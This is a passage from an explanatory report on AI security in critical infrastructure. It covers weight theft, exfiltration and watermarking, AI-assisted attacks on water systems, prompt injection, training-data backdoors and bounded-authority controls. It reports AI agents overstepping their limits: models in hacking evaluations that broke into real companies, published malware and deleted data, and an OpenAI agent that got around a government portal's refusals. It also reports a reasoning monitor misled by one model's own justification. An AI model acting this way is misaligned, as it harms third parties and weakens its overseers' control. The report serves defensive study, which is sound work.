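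RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. A company that sells access to its model has to connect it to the internet, and RAND did not think standard products could defend a connected system against a determined and capable state. Its definition of SL5 requires only that someone "could plausibly" claim that the system would stop most operations by such a state.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top two levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to the weights, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses. RAND thought its ratings might understate the threat, because the most advanced operations often go undiscovered for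 years.

### Where the companies stand

RAND called it "challenging and even controversial" to judge whether a real system meets a given level. Many of its experts believed companies already had many of the lower-level measures in place. In early 2025, however, Lahav and Nevo said companies had not sufficiently addressed many of the report's warnings. Their examples included a critical flaw in Meta's Llama software that could let an outsider run programs on the server holding the weights.

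In October 2026 OpenAI said it had designed its security programme for attackers ranging "from insider risks to cybercriminals to nation states", in a statement reproduced in Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026). Taken literally, that means aiming for SL4 or SL5. The statement includes no security level or outside assessment, so it does not show how close the company is to either.

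On 30 September, OpenAI found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations. He first appeared in court on 13 October. In response to the arrest, OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

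Later that month the security start-up Cathedral said it had broken into Anthropic's business systems. Its human researchers had tried for a few days and failed, but its AI agents got in within 12 hours through other companies' business software, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, including some customers' contact details, but said Cathedral had not reached its source code or model weights.

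Cathedral, which sells cybersecurity to the US government, and Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, disagree about how serious this was, and both have something to gain. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Washington Post. He thought Cathedral had found something big and Anthropic could have done much better, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026).

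Infobae describes an earlier case, in July, when three researchers from Hacktron AI went from OpenAI's public developer forum to its internal code repository in under 72 hours, spending less than $3,000 on AI services. The article argues that an AI company is two companies, one that guards its models closely and one that runs on ordinary office software. All three 2026 cases involved the second. They provide little evidence about how well the models are protected, because there is no report that anyone involved tried to take weights, and Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum.

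Information from the office side can still be valuable. A microphone can record an engineer explaining how a model is built, even though it cannot capture a trillion weights. RAND considered a model's architecture harder to protect than its weights, because the architecture is a small amount of information that many employees need to know. Salary records and private messages might also help an attacker decide whom to bribe.

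The lack of reported thefts is also weak evidence that none has happened. In early 2023 a hacker took details of OpenAI's technology from staff discussions but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its employees and board about the breach but not the FBI, and the public did not learn of it until the press reported it in July 2024 (*Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too*, Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2024).

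### How long it takes to copy the file

A stolen password fits in a text message, but the weights of a large model take time to transfer. At one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte file takes

2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 2,000,000 seconds ≈ 23 days

At 100 megabytes a second, the same file takes less than six hours. The protection depends on both the file's size and a limit on how fast data can leave. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that attackers could compress weights far more than standard practice suggests, so defenders should not count on the full 23 days.

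A delay helps only if someone might notice the theft while it is going on. If the chance of detection is p each day, a transfer lasting T days goes unnoticed with probability

(1 − p)^T

If an intruder has a 10 per cent chance of being detected each day, the chance of completing a 23-day transfer undetected is about 9 per cent. If the daily chance of detection is 1 per cent, the intruder's chance of success rises to 79 per cent. Brown and colleagues assumed a daily chance of detection of only 0.1 per cent, which would give the intruder a 98 per cent chance of success. Improving the monitoring can therefore matter as much as slowing the transfer.

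RAND's experts disagreed about limits on how fast data can leave a system. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would seriously disrupt normal work. One difficulty is that a popular service already sends out a lot of data. Brown and colleagues estimate that a typical user receives about ten pages of text, or 30 kilobytes, a day. A hundred million such users would receive three terabytes a day, more than the whole weights file.

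A limit on each server can be much stricter than a limit on the whole service. If 10,000 servers shared that traffic equally, each would send 300 megabytes a day and would need about 18 years to send two terabytes. A service that also produces images or video would need a looser limit, so Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the servers that hold the language model separate from those that send out the finished media.

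Network limits do not stop someone with physical access to the machines from copying the weights onto a two-terabyte drive that fits in a pocket. SL4 therefore bans personal devices near the computers that store the weights.

### Marking the weights

Brown and colleagues also tested a forensic watermark, a message hidden in the weights that would help an owner trace a stolen copy. The owner reads it from the weights, not from the model's answers, where providers put watermarks to detect distillation.

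The owner picks many weights at random and shifts each one slightly, raising some and lowering others in a secret pattern. To read the mark, the owner reverses the sign of the weights that the pattern lowered and adds up all the chosen weights. Suppose the owner shifts a million weights by 0.6 per cent of their standard deviation, σ. The weights' natural variations go in both directions and mostly cancel out, leaving a total of around 1,000σ, while the shifts all add up in the same direction, to 6,000σ. The mark stands out clearly to someone who knows the pattern, although each shift is too small to notice. Brown and colleagues chose the size of their shifts to give this ratio of six.

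The researchers marked the model with a 128-bit message, long enough to record when and in which data centre the owner marked a copy. If each data centre's copy has a different mark, the owner can tell where a stolen copy came from. Calculating the mark took a tenth of a second on one graphics processor. The researchers then trained the marked model on a further 1.2 million tokens of text, as a thief might do to adapt it. Fewer than 3 per cent of the stored bits changed, and an error-correcting code (extra bits used to repair errors) recovered the complete message.

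The test covered one layer and a short training run. In other experiments in the same study, the researchers trained a model on a billion tokens, about 800 times as many as in this test. They did not test whether a thief who suspected a watermark could remove it deliberately. Even a watermark that can't be removed doesn't prevent theft, and the owner can read it only after obtaining the stolen weights. It would be most useful if the thief published or sold the weights, and of little use if a foreign intelligence agency kept them to itself.

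### Capable models in attackers' hands

A developer may hold back a model because it is good at finding weaknesses in software. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, in which 12 technology companies would use its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview model to find and fix such weaknesses before attackers found them. POWER reports that the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Someone who had stolen the weights could have run the same search and kept the flaws secret.

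These figures come from Anthropic and its partners, several of which sell security products. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides independent support. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as among the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI began testing in 2023.

Grids and water systems are more vulnerable to such a model than most office networks. Their control software is often years or decades old, and POWER notes that installing a fix may require a planned outage, the vendor's help and a regulator's approval. A flaw can therefore stay unpatched for months or years after someone finds it.

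None of the known attacks on infrastructure involved stolen weights, but some involved AI. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations. One target was a water utility serving the Monterrey area. The industrial security company Dragos examined more than 350 files from the campaign, mostly programs written by the AI. Dragos reports in *AI in the Breach* that the attacker entered the utility's office network in January and had Claude survey it. Claude identified a server connected to the industrial equipment as a valuable target, although the attacker had not previously shown interest in such equipment. The attempt to log in to the server failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

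Dragos saw no new kind of industrial attack in this case. The AI used well-known methods, but it did in hours what might otherwise have taken days or weeks, and it supplied knowledge of industrial systems that the attacker seemed to lack. Providers' control was also limited, since the wider campaign continued for up to three months on commercial services even though the providers could have closed the accounts.

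NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a warning issued in August, describes attackers using AI-generated programs against Siemens programmable logic controllers in the United States. These small industrial computers run pumps, valves and motors. The agencies believed the attackers were probably exploring their targets and preparing for later disruption. Water systems in several states had a wave of cyber incidents in the preceding weeks. Some experts suspected Iran, but federal officials had not formally linked it to the incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked* (2026).

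Laboratory tests suggest that the best models can go further than these attackers did. In tests by the consultancy Booz Allen on an isolated copy of a factory network, frontier models achieved all eight goals they were set, including taking control of a robotic arm. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the controls, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). The models had to wait for a person's approval before anything moved. Firewalls and other defences slowed them down, but the models often found another way.

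Frenos, another cybersecurity company, tested only whether models could plan an attack. It gave ten models information about a simulated target, the access they would start with, the available actions and a goal, then checked in simulation whether each plan would have worked. Three of the six frontier models succeeded in about 90 per cent of attempts and the other three in 18 to 32 per cent, according to Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*. It is unclear whether the weaker three were less capable or refused more often. If they refused more often, someone who stole their weights could train them to stop refusing.

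Frenos has a commercial interest in these results, because fear of such attacks helps sell its services. It has not named the models, so nobody can repeat the test. The company acknowledged that some plans left out necessary steps or assumed access the attacker didn't have, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. It also said the tests do not show that a model can choose and attack a real plant without human direction.

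An industrial plant can also be hard to damage even after an attacker has broken in. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a review by the security company Kaspersky of about 40 attacks on industrial organisations, few of which affected machinery. An intruder who understood refrigeration destroyed the compressors at an Israeli food producer, but the harmful part of a program aimed at Israeli water plants was unfinished. Such engineering knowledge normally takes years to acquire. A capable model may already contain some of it, and a stolen copy would make it available to anyone.

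### When similar models are free to download

Stealing a model's weights makes less difference if attackers can legally download a model that is nearly as good. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can then run these open-weight models without supervision and remove their safeguards.

In mid-2026, AISI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones at hacking. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Safeguards hardly hindered the tests. One long run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the closed models it matched. The security company XBOW also found that cheaper models, including some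 open-weight ones, were very good at many hacking tasks, according to CyberScoop.

Defenders also need open models. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* points out that the most capable American models for security work are available only to a few hundred approved organisations, and that nobody can know in advance who will be attacked. It argues that open models may be the only realistic basis for most countries' cyber defence in the near term.

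Even a lead of a few months over open models can be valuable. Suppose a new closed model can find a certain flaw in a controller, its developer reports the flaw immediately, and an equally good open model appears five months later. A utility that takes a year to install the fix is exposed to users of the open model for seven months, even without a theft. If someone steals the closed model's weights on the first day, the utility is exposed for all twelve months. A utility that installs the fix within five months is exposed only if the weights are stolen. Open models therefore weaken the case for guarding weights more when operators are slower to update their equipment.

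The gap may also be wider for the abilities that matter most. In Frenos's test, the best open-weight model succeeded in 36 per cent of attempts and the best closed model in 93 per cent. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will reproduce the April jump. A thief might also take a model months before its release, which would add to its lead over open models. Alternatively, the thief might publish the stolen weights, creating an open-weight model that the developer had decided not to release.

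Utilities cannot control whether model weights are stolen, but the measures they can take work against attackers with any model. US agencies advise them to list all their controllers, install available fixes and disconnect the controllers from the internet. Dragos adds that they should monitor their industrial networks for intruders who get past these defences. The attack on the water utility in Monterrey got no further than a login page protected by a single password.

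## AI assistants and agents in control rooms

The attacker in Monterrey used AI from outside the water utility. A utility may also install its own AI to search its manuals, sort its alarms or suggest what to do about a fault. An AI assistant gives advice that a person acts on, while an agent acts directly. Most of these products contain a large language model, and they can cause harm even if nobody breaks into the control room. An outsider may corrupt the text the model reads or was trained on, or the model may take a harmful action that nobody asked for.

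### A constructed example

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, survey the risks of advanced AI in critical infrastructure for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They illustrate these risks with an accident at an electricity transmission company. It is a constructed example, not a real event:

1. The company installs a vendor's AI assistant to help with incidents, maintenance plans and operating decisions. The assistant retrieves passages from engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout and the vendor's advisories.
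2. An attacker corrupts one of these sources before it reaches the company.
3. During a disturbance, the assistant recommends a switching action (opening or closing a circuit breaker) that is plausible but unsafe.
4. The operator, who is dealing with many alarms and has little time, accepts the recommendation because it seems to follow procedure.
5. The switching puts more stress on neighbouring parts of the grid. Other software reuses the same wrong information, which delays the recovery.

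The three-line grid used earlier gives a numerical version of this example. Line A carries 0.10 from bus 1 to bus 3, line B carries 0.06 from bus 2 to bus 3, and line C carries 0.04 from bus 1 to bus 2. Suppose line A can safely carry 0.12, and a corrupted maintenance note leads the assistant to recommend opening line C. Opening C would force all 0.14 of the power entering at bus 1 along A, which is 17 per cent more than A can safely carry. The recommendation might still look harmless, because C carries the least power of the three lines.

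If a protective relay then disconnects A, it saves the line from damage but cuts bus 1's last connection. The supply to bus 3 falls by seven-eighths, from 0.16 to the 0.02 that enters at bus 2, even though every meter reading was correct throughout.

### Five dimensions of risk

A security team would normally sort this accident by type of attack. Parts of it could count as prompt injection, data poisoning, a supply-chain compromise or deception of an operator. Thapa and colleagues argue that these labels are useful but don't explain how one bad document becomes a problem for the whole grid. They propose five dimensions instead and sort 226 publications among them, counting some under more than one.

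| Dimension | In the grid example | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| New capabilities | The attacker uses AI to produce a convincing false document for this company | 157 |
| Routes of entry | The false text arrives through a supplier's documents or a model update | 65 |
| Spread between systems | Other tools reuse the wrong information and neighbouring lines take on extra load | 23 |
| Control authority | The operator formally decides but has no time to question the advice | 40 |
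| Capacity to respond | The company and the vendor have not agreed who should find the fault or switch the assistant off | 35 |

Lists of attacks tend to leave out the last two dimensions. An operator can keep the formal power to decide but lose the practical ability, because the recommendation is hard to check and time is short. Capacity to respond also affects prevention. If a company has no list of the AI tools its staff use, it can't tell which tools read the corrupted document. Some of them may be what Thapa and colleagues call shadow AI, such as a public chatbot that an engineer uses for troubleshooting without approval.

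The publication counts show how much researchers have written about each dimension, not how often such failures happen. The evidence is thinnest for spread between systems, the step that would turn one operator's mistake into a large blackout. Thapa and colleagues acknowledge this, and also warn that choosing the five dimensions before sorting the publications may favour risks that fit the scheme.

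The argument for taking the spread of faults seriously is that many companies may depend on the same model. If several grid operators buy assistants built on one model, a fault in it can affect all of them on the same day, even if no power line connects them. Similarly, two copies of a model in a nuclear plant give the same wrong answer to the same input.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text. In the grid example, this stream would contain the vendor's instructions to the assistant, the operator's question, and the passages the search software found in the manuals. Developers put markers between these parts and train the model to follow the instructions and treat the rest as information. But the model learned this distinction from examples, and nothing in the calculation enforces it. If a retrieved passage contains a sentence worded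 as an instruction, the model may follow it as if it came from the operator or the vendor, which is called prompt injection.

Databases once had a similar weakness. Some websites pasted a visitor's text directly into a database command, so the database could run what the visitor typed as part of the command. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. A language model has no equivalent way to keep instructions and text separate, because it needs to interpret the text of a manual to answer a question about it.

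Access rules can stop outsiders from editing the company's own manuals, which would prevent some versions of the example. They can't do the same for the vendor advisories, emails and web pages that outsiders are supposed to write for the assistant to read.

A corrupted document can also cause harm without containing instructions. If it lists the safe limit for line A as 0.15 instead of 0.12, an assistant that repeats the figure accurately will give dangerous advice. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents would not prevent this.

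How often prompt injection succeeds depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (requests worded to get past a model's refusals). In the original evaluations of most of these defences, attack success rates were near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

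Models have changed a lot since then, so the 90 per cent figure may not apply to an assistant that a utility buys today. The difference between the two sets of results still matters when reading a vendor's test, because a defence that stops a fixed list of known attacks may fail against someone who studies it first. Similarly, the ballot-scanner models seemed to resist a standard attack until the researchers changed the attack.

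Even a low success rate may not be enough if the attacker can keep trying. If each planted document has a 1 per cent chance of working, and an attacker plants 100 of them, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

provided the attempts are independent. Thapa and colleagues add that researchers usually test defences on one model, with standard data and one kind of attack. Someone attacking a utility could combine prompt injection with poisoned data, help from an employee or tampering with the equipment itself.

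A more reliable approach is to limit what a successful injection can achieve. For example, a developer can give the model that reads outside documents no access to tools and let it return only a fixed kind of answer, such as the name of a line or a number. Ordinary software then passes the answer on. A field that accepts only numbers blocks injected instructions, but an injection can still make the model return a wrong number.

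### Poisoning and backdoors

An attacker can also act earlier, by poisoning the model during training. In the grid example, the attacker could add misleading material to the vendor's training text. The assistant might then behave normally until an incident report contained a certain phrase, and then recommend the unsafe switching.

In *AI Integrity*, a June 2026 report to US policymakers, Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They describe three forms of subversion. The mildest is a general political bias, which ordinary testing can detect fairly easily. The next is a backdoor that responds to a trigger. The most serious is a "secret loyalty", in which a model works towards the attacker's goals in many situations without any trigger. They judged that current models lacked the abilities needed for a secret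 loyalty, but might soon have them.

Simple backdoors already work. Banerjee and Aarne cite an October 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers and others planted one in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At each size, about 250 malicious documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared.

Surprisingly, the number of poisoned documents needed stayed almost the same as models grew. Larger models train on more text, so 250 documents make up a smaller share of it. If an attacker had to corrupt a fixed percentage of the training text, larger models would be harder to poison. A roughly constant number has the opposite effect, because the poisoned documents get harder to find as the collection grows. If a developer trained on a billion documents and auditors read a random million, the auditors would have a 22 per cent chance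 of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned documents, and they would also have to recognise it.

However, the largest of these models was much smaller than today's leading ones. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size, which goes beyond what the experiment tested. Gibberish is also easy to notice and does little harm in a control room. The experiment does not show that 250 documents could teach a model to give convincing but dangerous switching advice.

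The report also describes a case outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone and without access to the Chinese company DeepSeek's systems, placed malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek used the text to train its R1 model, and users could then get past the model's safety training.

A utility would struggle to find a backdoor by testing. It would probably try the assistant on past incidents, and Thapa and colleagues note that a backdoored model can pass such tests if none contains the trigger. A vendor's digital signature doesn't help either, because the vendor would have signed the model with the backdoor already in it.

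Banerjee and Aarne describe four kinds of defence, all of which they consider underdeveloped. Developers can secure the computers they use for training, check and record the training data, examine finished models for hidden behaviour, and monitor models in use so as to block harmful actions. They recommend that the US government support this work in four ways:

- Intelligence agencies should test the security of AI companies' infrastructure, and private security companies should try to poison leading models.
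- NIST should write voluntary frameworks with specific technical guidance on protecting AI systems.
- The Department of Homeland Security should set up a centre where AI developers and security agencies can share information about threats.
- The government's advanced research agencies should recruit three programme managers to work on detecting subversion, securing infrastructure and controlling models in use.

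The first recommendation would probably add most to the evidence, because it would show whether the October result holds for the models that companies sell. The proposals are mainly for developers. A utility that rents a model can't inspect its training data or weights, so monitoring is the only one of the four defences that the utility largely controls.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

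An AI system can also cause harm when nobody has tampered with its inputs or training. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) revealed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and substantially changed its explanation of the first three.

All four happened in hacking exercises that an outside company had built. Each exercise gave the model a fictional scenario, a target machine and a secret to retrieve from it. The models had permission to attack this simulated target. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The instructions did not list the systems in the exercise. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its products.

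Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and needed an email address to register an account. To get one, it tried to pay for a phone number, using login details for payment services and looking for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service. It then published three versions of the package, and 15 systems installed it. One of those systems leaked login details, which the model used to enter a real security company's database.

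Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. In its written reasoning, the model correctly identified the company as real, but treated it as part of the exercise because the name matched and the network could reach it. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It broke into unrelated organisations' accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task.

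In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models' reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. In September, it concluded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote. It then identified two faults in the models themselves: biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

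The evidence came partly from resampling, in which researchers restart a model from a point in the original record, change what it sees and compare its next actions. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same outputs one at a time, without the preceding history, were much more likely to interpret the outputs as coming from a real system. Opus 4.7 responded better to such changes, and was much less likely to continue when the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. The research model seems to have stopped by luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

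Newer models did better, but not well enough to rely on. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, against about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because before every harmful action the newer models said, this time correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

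Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the original incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, caught the behaviour reliably. Another type of monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. A utility that monitors an agent should therefore check its actions against independent facts rather than depend on the agent's explanation.

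Anthropic considers the incidents serious but found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. It thinks isolating the tests properly would have prevented them. That may be true of these four incidents, but tests cannot always be isolated. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately connected it. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models.

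### The Medicare statistics portal

Anthropic expects such behaviour to be unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to hack anything. But an incident involving an OpenAI agent shows that an ordinary research task can also lead to a break-in. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that the agent was supposed to find publicly available statistics.

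The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health insurance programme. Anyone could request reports from the portal. The agent hid instructions in such requests and got the server to run them without a password or a private account. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

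Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the portal had repeatedly refused the agent's requests and the agent had found a way around the refusals. The agent had permission to use the public service but not to run its own instructions on the server. It lacked the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models, so the case is weak evidence about how those models behave.

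In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its models had accessed government websites in unauthorised ways, and apologised for the access and for its response. OpenAI concluded that its models had taken actions it "did not intend", but found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or deleted anything. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

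The delay in reporting the breach was more troubling than the damage. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs, but did not notify Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI emailed the notice to a public inbox for security tips, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Australia's own systems had not detected the breach, and the government's investigation will examine why, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported.

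The first accounts were also incomplete. Marles said the models' interactions with three other government sites appeared entirely normal. TechRadar reports that OpenAI later described agents using an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system, and another agent inferring hidden details of a fire-history database in New South Wales. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. It rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

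Thapa and colleagues propose counting this kind of delay by measuring the time from the first unsafe action until someone has confirmed that the danger is contained. This includes the time people need to interpret an alarm, decide what to do and get approval. They argue that this is the important figure for infrastructure, although researchers usually report how accurately or how quickly a detector identifies an attack. A statistics portal can withstand a delay of 83 days, but an overloaded power line may allow only minutes.

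### Bounded authority

None of these incidents happened in a control room, but they show why a written instruction is a weak limit on an agent. Telling a model that it has no internet access does not remove that access. Bounded authority means using controls outside the model to limit what an AI system can do, whatever the model has read or concluded. Thapa and colleagues call a similar arrangement bounded deployment, which restricts an AI system's permissions, its connections and how much harm it can cause.

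The first control is narrow permissions. The grid assistant needs to read manuals and measurements, and perhaps draft a switching order, but it doesn't need an account that can send the order to a breaker. Permissions must limit the kind of request as well as the destination. A list of approved websites would not have stopped the Medicare breach, because the statistics portal would have been on it. A separate program that let the agent choose only a medicine, a place and a year, and then wrote the request, would have left no room for hidden instructions.

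The second is to prefer reversible actions. A company might let an agent change the order of maintenance jobs on its own, because staff can restore the original order. An opened breaker can in principle be closed again, but closing it won't repair a transformer that the overload has already damaged. Backups might restore the records that Opus 4.7 deleted, but nothing can undo its download of user data.

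The third is an independent interlock, a device or program that blocks a dangerous action whoever orders it. In the three-line grid, an interlock could calculate the flows that would follow from opening line C. It would find a flow of 0.14 on line A, above the limit of 0.12, and block the order. The calculation is the same whether the order comes from an operator, an assistant or an intruder, and text in a document cannot change the result.

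This works only if the interlock has its own information. If it took line A's limit from the same corrupted document, it would use 0.15 and allow the switching. False meter readings like those described earlier could also make it respond incorrectly. An interlock blocks only the dangers its designers anticipated, and one that is too strict could prevent an unusual but necessary action in an emergency.

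The fourth is to require a person to approve an action before it takes effect. Human approval can cover situations that no interlock was designed for, and official guidance on AI in operational technology also relies on it. But in the grid example, the operator approved the unsafe action.

### Operators who approve by habit

People who work with an automated system that is usually right tend to stop checking it. Researchers call this automation bias, and it existed long before language models. Thapa and colleagues think language models make it worse because their answers are persuasive and people use them for many more tasks.

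Approving an assistant's recommendations without checking them can be a reasonable response to the workload. Suppose an assistant makes 200 recommendations a week, one in 1,000 is unsafe, and a proper check takes three minutes. Checking everything would take ten hours a week and find one unsafe recommendation about every five weeks. An operator who checks one in ten saves nine hours a week but misses nine in ten of the unsafe recommendations. If the vendor improves the assistant so that only one in 10,000 is unsafe, one will appear about once a year, and the operator will have even less reason to check.

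These averages describe random errors, but an attacker can make the unsafe recommendation arrive during a storm, when the operator has the least time. A check may also fail because it relies on the same source as the recommendation. If the operator opens the manual that the assistant cited, the corrupted page will seem to confirm the advice. The two checks then have a common cause of failure, as two safety channels do when they share a sensor.

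One remedy is to ask operators for fewer approvals. If interlocks reject the clearly dangerous orders and staff can easily reverse most of the rest, perhaps five of the 200 recommendations need a decision. Checking five takes 15 minutes a week, so an employer can reasonably expect a full check of each. The operator also needs independent data to check them against, such as live measurements or a separately stored copy of the line limits. Thapa and colleagues recommend that the system show the uncertainty of its advice, the sources of its information, the limits the action would break and the alternatives. A fluent explanation from the assistant is not an independent check, because it can be just as convincing when the answer is wrong.

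A company can also test its operators by occasionally inserting a false recommendation that the system will never carry out, much as airports add images of weapons to the X-ray pictures that security staff examine. These tests would show how often operators notice a mistake and give them practice in refusing. Operators who refuse also have to know what to do next, so they need enough practice at running the grid unaided that they can switch the assistant off in the middle of an emergency.

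## Laws and official guidance on the security of AI in infrastructure

The EU AI Act mentions adversarial examples and poisoned training data, but its duties for AI in infrastructure do not apply until December 2027. In North America, power companies must follow detailed cybersecurity standards that contain nothing specific to learned models. Government agencies have published voluntary guidance on such models. Laws in California and New York cover the security of model weights, but only at the largest AI developers.

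### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts most of its duties on providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own names. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*. Robustness here means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The Act suggests achieving this through redundancy, such as a backup system, but a second copy of the same model would repeat the first one's mistakes.

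The paragraph on cybersecurity deals with attackers. A high-risk system must withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit its weaknesses to change how it is used, what it produces or how well it works, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains. The provider's measures have to suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must address four weaknesses specific to AI, which Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, lists with the full text:

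- Data and model poisoning corrupts the training data or a ready-made component used in training.
- Adversarial examples include the printed noise that makes a model read an empty bubble as a vote.
- Confidentiality attacks probably include queries and chip measurements that reveal a model's parameters.
- Model flaws are a category that the Act does not define. It might cover a translator that takes thousands of times too long over a short text.

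Providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks. A single successful attack therefore doesn't prove that the provider broke the law.

The reference to unauthorised third parties does not clearly cover a customer who copies a model through a paid account, because the customer is an authorised user and does not change the model's outputs. Only the later mention of confidentiality attacks clearly applies. When an agent breaks into a government website while pursuing its assigned task, no third party is involved. Article 14, on human oversight, is more relevant to that case. It also requires providers to help the people overseeing a system stay aware of automation bias.

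### Which infrastructure systems are high-risk

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's preamble, which guides its interpretation but is not binding, says that a safety component directly protects the infrastructure or people but is not needed for the infrastructure to function. It gives the example of a system that monitors water pressure, and excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

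A classifier that warns of a voltage collapse would probably count as a safety component under the EU AI Act. A model that forecasts the next day's electricity demand probably would not, because its main purpose is to schedule generators, even though a wrong forecast can lead to power cuts. The Act's exclusion for cybersecurity would probably also cover machine-learning models that detect false meter readings. Article 15 may therefore not apply to some of the models that attackers have most reason to target, including these detectors, which researchers have repeatedly fooled.

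### Whether a ballot scanner is covered

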